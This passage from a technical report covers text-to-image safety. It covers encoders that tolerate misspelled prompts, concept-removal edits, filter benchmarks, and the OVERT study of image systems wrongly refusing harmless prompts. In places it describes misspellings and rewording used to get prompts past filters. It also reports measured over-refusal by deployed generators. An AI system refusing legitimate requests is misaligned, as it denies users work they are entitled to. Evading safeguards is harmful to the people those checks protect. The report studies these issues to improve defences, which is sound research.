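| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 0.64% | 0.46% |
| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 0.96% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 2.16% | 0.62% |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 2.70% | 1.44% |

With two edits, the score fell by 5.77 points instead of 8.54, so the new encoder prevented about a third of the loss. It also lowered the score for correctly spelled prompts by half a point, though by only 0.1 points with SDXL. The benefit for a single edit is uncertain, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored slightly higher with its original encoder on another caption collection, Flickr30k (30.72 against 30.37).

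The flagged pictures connect the two kinds of failure. With the original encoder, two edits to harmless captions more than tripled the share of pictures that the filter flagged, while LEAF kept that share close to its starting value. It is unclear from the figures whether the flagged pictures were explicit or the filter was wrong. Either way, a system that blocks flagged pictures would deny a picture to a user who made a harmless request.

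Training an encoder to tolerate misspellings can also make it confuse real words, such as "bear" and "beer". The ban on edits that create new English words was important during training because it limited this confusion. In a test of image recognition with ImageNet's object names, training lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5% without the ban and to 72.6% with it.

Another approach leaves the encoder unchanged and trains the denoising network to cope with bad embeddings. *Evaluating Robustness in Latent Diffusion Models via Embedding Level Augmentation* tried this with Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL by replacing some of the prompt's token vectors with zeros or multiplying them by random noise during training. On misspelled prompts, this training reportedly gave better results in 65% of cases with Stable Diffusion 3. This is weak evidence, because three equally good models would reach 67% by chance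 if a win by either of the two trained versions over the original counts. With correctly spelled prompts, the version trained with noise produced pictures less like the training pictures for seven of eleven objects.

### Stopping forbidden pictures at three stages

Some prompt checks go beyond word lists and ordinary text classifiers. Latent Guard, which Zhang and colleagues cover in their survey, adds a small trained network to CLIP's text encoder. The network places forbidden prompts close to the concepts they express, and the filter blocks any prompt within a set distance of a forbidden concept. GuardT2I turns a garbled prompt into ordinary language, then applies a word list and a classifier to the result.

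Concept removal changes the generator itself. In one version, the developer edits the matrix that cross-attention applies to the prompt's embeddings:

min over W of ‖Wc_f − W′c_a‖², subject to ‖Wc_o − W′c_o‖² < δ.

W′ is the old matrix and W is the new one. The embedding c_f represents the forbidden concept, and c_a represents a harmless replacement, such as "modesty" for "nudity". The condition keeps the response to other concepts, c_o, within a small distance δ of the original response. This problem has a direct mathematical solution, so the edit is quick. Other methods fine-tune the denoising network.

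Inference guidance is a less invasive alternative that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and steers each picture away from forbidden concepts during generation. Anyone who runs an open model can easily remove this step.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested nine of these internal defences on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the table includes five of them. The risk columns show the share of forbidden requests that produced at least one forbidden picture in two attempts. The last two columns describe the effect on ordinary pictures.

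| Defence | Sexual content | Violence | Disturbing content | Illegal activities | FID | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | – | 30.97 |
| SLD (guidance) | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 14.90 | 29.99 |
| UCE (direct edit) | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 16.60 | 29.65 |
| SafetyDPO (fine-tuning) | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 15.82 | 30.00 |
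| MACE (fine-tuning) | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 36.52 | 25.08 |
| TRCE (fine-tuning) | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 12.11 | 30.48 |

The benchmark gives no FID for the unmodified model, which suggests that it compares each defended model's pictures with the original model's. If so, a higher FID means that the defence changed ordinary pictures more, though they may not look worse.

MACE gives the strongest protection in three of the four categories, but it lowers the CLIP score for ordinary prompts by 5.89 points. In Gao and colleagues' main test, deliberate misspellings lowered the score by 4.40 points. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ, but MACE can apparently damage fidelity about as much as an attack does, and it affects every user.

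TRCE, from 2025, shows that strong protection doesn't always have this drawback. It reduced the risk for sexual content from 97.6% to 3.2% and lowered the score on ordinary prompts by only half a point. Its protection against illegal activities was much weaker. Four of the six people who built the benchmark also helped to develop TRCE, so its good results need independent confirmation.

SPEED, another method from 2025, reduced the risk for political content from 91.4% to 20.1% without lowering the CLIP score. But the risk for copyrighted material rose slightly, from 82.6% to 85.4%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that different kinds of forbidden content need different defences. Two other methods left the generator unusable when the researchers tried to train them against copyrighted and political content.

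These results come from plain forbidden requests, not from prompts designed to bypass a defence. According to the 2024 survey, only three of the model-editing methods it covered had addressed both kinds of prompt. Those three repeatedly search for prompts that revive the removed concept and train the model against them as well.

Image checks come last. They can catch a forbidden picture whatever wording produced it, but only if they recognise its content. The image classifiers in the benchmark's filter tests often failed to recognise such content.

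### Damage to related concepts

The formula for concept removal shows why an edit can affect more than its target. For any embedding e, the edit changes the layer's output by (W − W′)e. Suppose a related concept has the embedding r = 0.8c_f + u, and the edit has no effect on u. Then

(W − W′)r = 0.8 · (W − W′)c_f,

so the related concept undergoes 80% of the change intended for the forbidden one. An edit against blood, for instance, might also affect red paint or a medical illustration. The developer can add red paint to the protected concepts, but nobody can list everything that users might legitimately request. Shan and colleagues observed a similar spread when their poisoned pictures of one concept damaged its neighbours.

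An average over general prompts can hide this damage, as it can hide the poisoning of a single concept. If ten of 1,000 ordinary test prompts concern a related concept, and removal lowers their scores from 31 to 21, the average falls by only 0.1 points. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured general quality, so their results don't show how much each defence damaged related concepts.

### How often systems refuse harmless requests

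Safety filters can also stop a user from getting any picture. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this with 1,800 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a request to illustrate a tutorial on using fireworks to destroy buildings in the game Minecraft. Most of the prompts came from a collection of similar questions for chatbots, which a language model rewrote as picture requests. The researchers used another model's refusals to help select prompts likely to be refused. For comparison, they also wrote harmful counterparts, 1,785 of which remained after filtering.

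The table gives the average results. A response to a harmful prompt counts as safe if the system refuses or produces a harmless picture.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
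| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT website | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |

Because the prompts were selected to provoke refusals, the rates don't describe everyday use. Current services may behave differently from these older systems. A small share of the refusals counted as wrongful may have been justified, since human reviewers disagreed with the "harmless" label for up to 8% of the prompts they checked in any category.

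Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.898 between wrongful refusals and safety, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For example, DALL·E 3's website refused 19 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than its programming interface did, but also 33 points more of the harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the website uses the same filters with stricter rules.

The correlation does not mean that every filter must make this trade-off. When accessed through the programming interface, DALL·E 3 refused more harmful prompts and fewer harmless ones than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro. Cheng and colleagues credit its text filter, which uses a language model. A filter can improve on both measures if it gets better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones, but making it stricter without doing so improves one at the expense of the other.

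Some refusals had little to do with the danger of the request. For prompts about illegal activities, the DALL·E 3 website refused 74% of the harmless ones and 67% of the harmful ones. It rejected a video game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes but accepted the paired request for a realistic scene. FLUX1.1 Pro, which checks finished pictures, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts about violence but only 10% of the harmful ones about individuals' privacy. It is hard to tell from a picture alone whether it violates someone's privacy.

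Cheng and colleagues also had a language model reword the harmless prompts to avoid refusals. For prompts about illegal activities, the refusal rate fell from 74% to 3% on the DALL·E 3 website and from 48% to 2% on Imagen 3. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their meaning. Imagen 3 had accepted 52% of the original prompts, so fewer users might have received the picture they wanted after rewriting. The DALL·E 3 website had accepted only 26%, so rewriting could still have been worthwhile there.

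### Why a good filter can block mostly harmless requests

The number of legitimate requests a filter blocks for each forbidden one it stops depends heavily on the share of requests that are forbidden. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 (1%) are forbidden. If its filter catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest, it stops 95 forbidden requests and 495 legitimate ones, or about five legitimate requests for each forbidden one.

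In general, the number of legitimate requests blocked per forbidden one is

b(1 − p) / (rp),

where p is the share of requests that are forbidden, r the share of those that the filter catches, and b the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks. If 10% of the requests were forbidden, the same filter would block only about one legitimate request for every two forbidden ones. An operator therefore can't judge the filter by r and b alone.

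Suppose the operator of the original service makes the filter stricter, so that it catches 99% of forbidden requests but wrongly blocks 10% of legitimate ones. It now blocks four more forbidden requests and 495 more legitimate ones, or about 124 legitimate requests for each additional forbidden one. That may be acceptable if the forbidden pictures would cause serious harm, but not if they would only be a minor breach of the rules.

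### Whether a better generator needs a better filter

A generator that interprets misspelled words better seems to need a filter that recognises them equally well. This is an inference rather than the result of a direct experiment. In an invented example, an attacker sends 100 misspelled forbidden requests, and a simple word list lets 90 through. If the generator interprets 20% of those correctly, it produces 18 forbidden pictures. If better training raises that share to 70%, it produces 63, although the filter has not changed. A filter that recognised the misspellings and let only 10 through would reduce the number to 7.

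The argument is convincing for filters that check the prompt's wording, but weaker for the other safeguards. An image check examines the result, and may detect a clearly drawn forbidden object more easily than a garbled one. A more tolerant encoder could also help concept removal. If a misspelled word gets nearly the same vector as the correct one, an edit that covers the correct word should cover the misspelling too.

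The filter can use the same improvement as the generator. Developers often build content filters on CLIP, so Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether CLIP could still find the right picture after an attacker had edited its description. With the original encoders, CLIP ranked the right picture first for 49.1% of the unedited descriptions and 30.7% of those with two edits. With encoders trained to resist attacks, the figures were 48.7% and 40.2%. The results suggest that these encoders could make a filter more robust, but the test used ordinary photographs and didn't measure how many forbidden requests such a filter would catch.

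The order of the steps also matters. If a service checks the prompt before correcting its spelling, the check is run on the disguised word but the generator receives the plain one, so the correction helps the attacker. Checking the final text avoids this problem and also covers anything a rewriter has added. GuardT2I follows this principle by putting the prompt into ordinary language before checking it.

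A tolerant filter can block harmless requests. If it treats every word one letter away from "gun" as a disguised "gun", it will block a request for chewing gum. The rule from LEAF's training could help here too, if the filter treated a string as a misspelling only when it isn't an English word.

Spelling correction, prompt rewriting and robust encoders can therefore serve both purposes, as long as they also improve the safety check. A model that checks the finished picture against the request and the operator's rules could also serve both. Word lists and concept removal only prevent forbidden pictures, and don't help when the generator produces the wrong picture for an ordinary prompt.

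### What a joint test should report

Separate tests of fidelity and safety can miss a defence that improves one and harms the other. A joint test would run the same system, with the same settings, on all of the following:

- Ordinary prompts, both correctly spelled and misspelled, to find the share refused and the share that produce a matching picture.
- Forbidden requests in plain, misspelled and deliberately disguised wording, to find the share that produce a forbidden picture.
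- Harmless prompts that sound dangerous or concern something close to a removed concept, scored like the ordinary prompts.

An evaluation of a defence should also report visual quality and the time needed per picture, since an effective defence can still be too slow or too damaging to use.

Existing measures cover parts of this. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* turns its before-and-after comparison of CLIP scores into a robustness score:

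(1 − |original − changed| / original) × 100%.

In the LEAF results for two edits, the score is 73% with the original encoder and 81% with the new one. But a generator that ignored the prompt and always drew the same picture could score close to 100%, because its pictures would be equally poor before and after the edits, so readers also need the original CLIP score.

Refusals can distort any score based on pictures, because a refused prompt has no picture to score. Suppose a system refuses 30 of 100 misspelled but harmless prompts and draws the right thing for 63 of the other 70. Then 90% of the pictures it generates are correct, but only 63% of the prompts produce what the user asked for.
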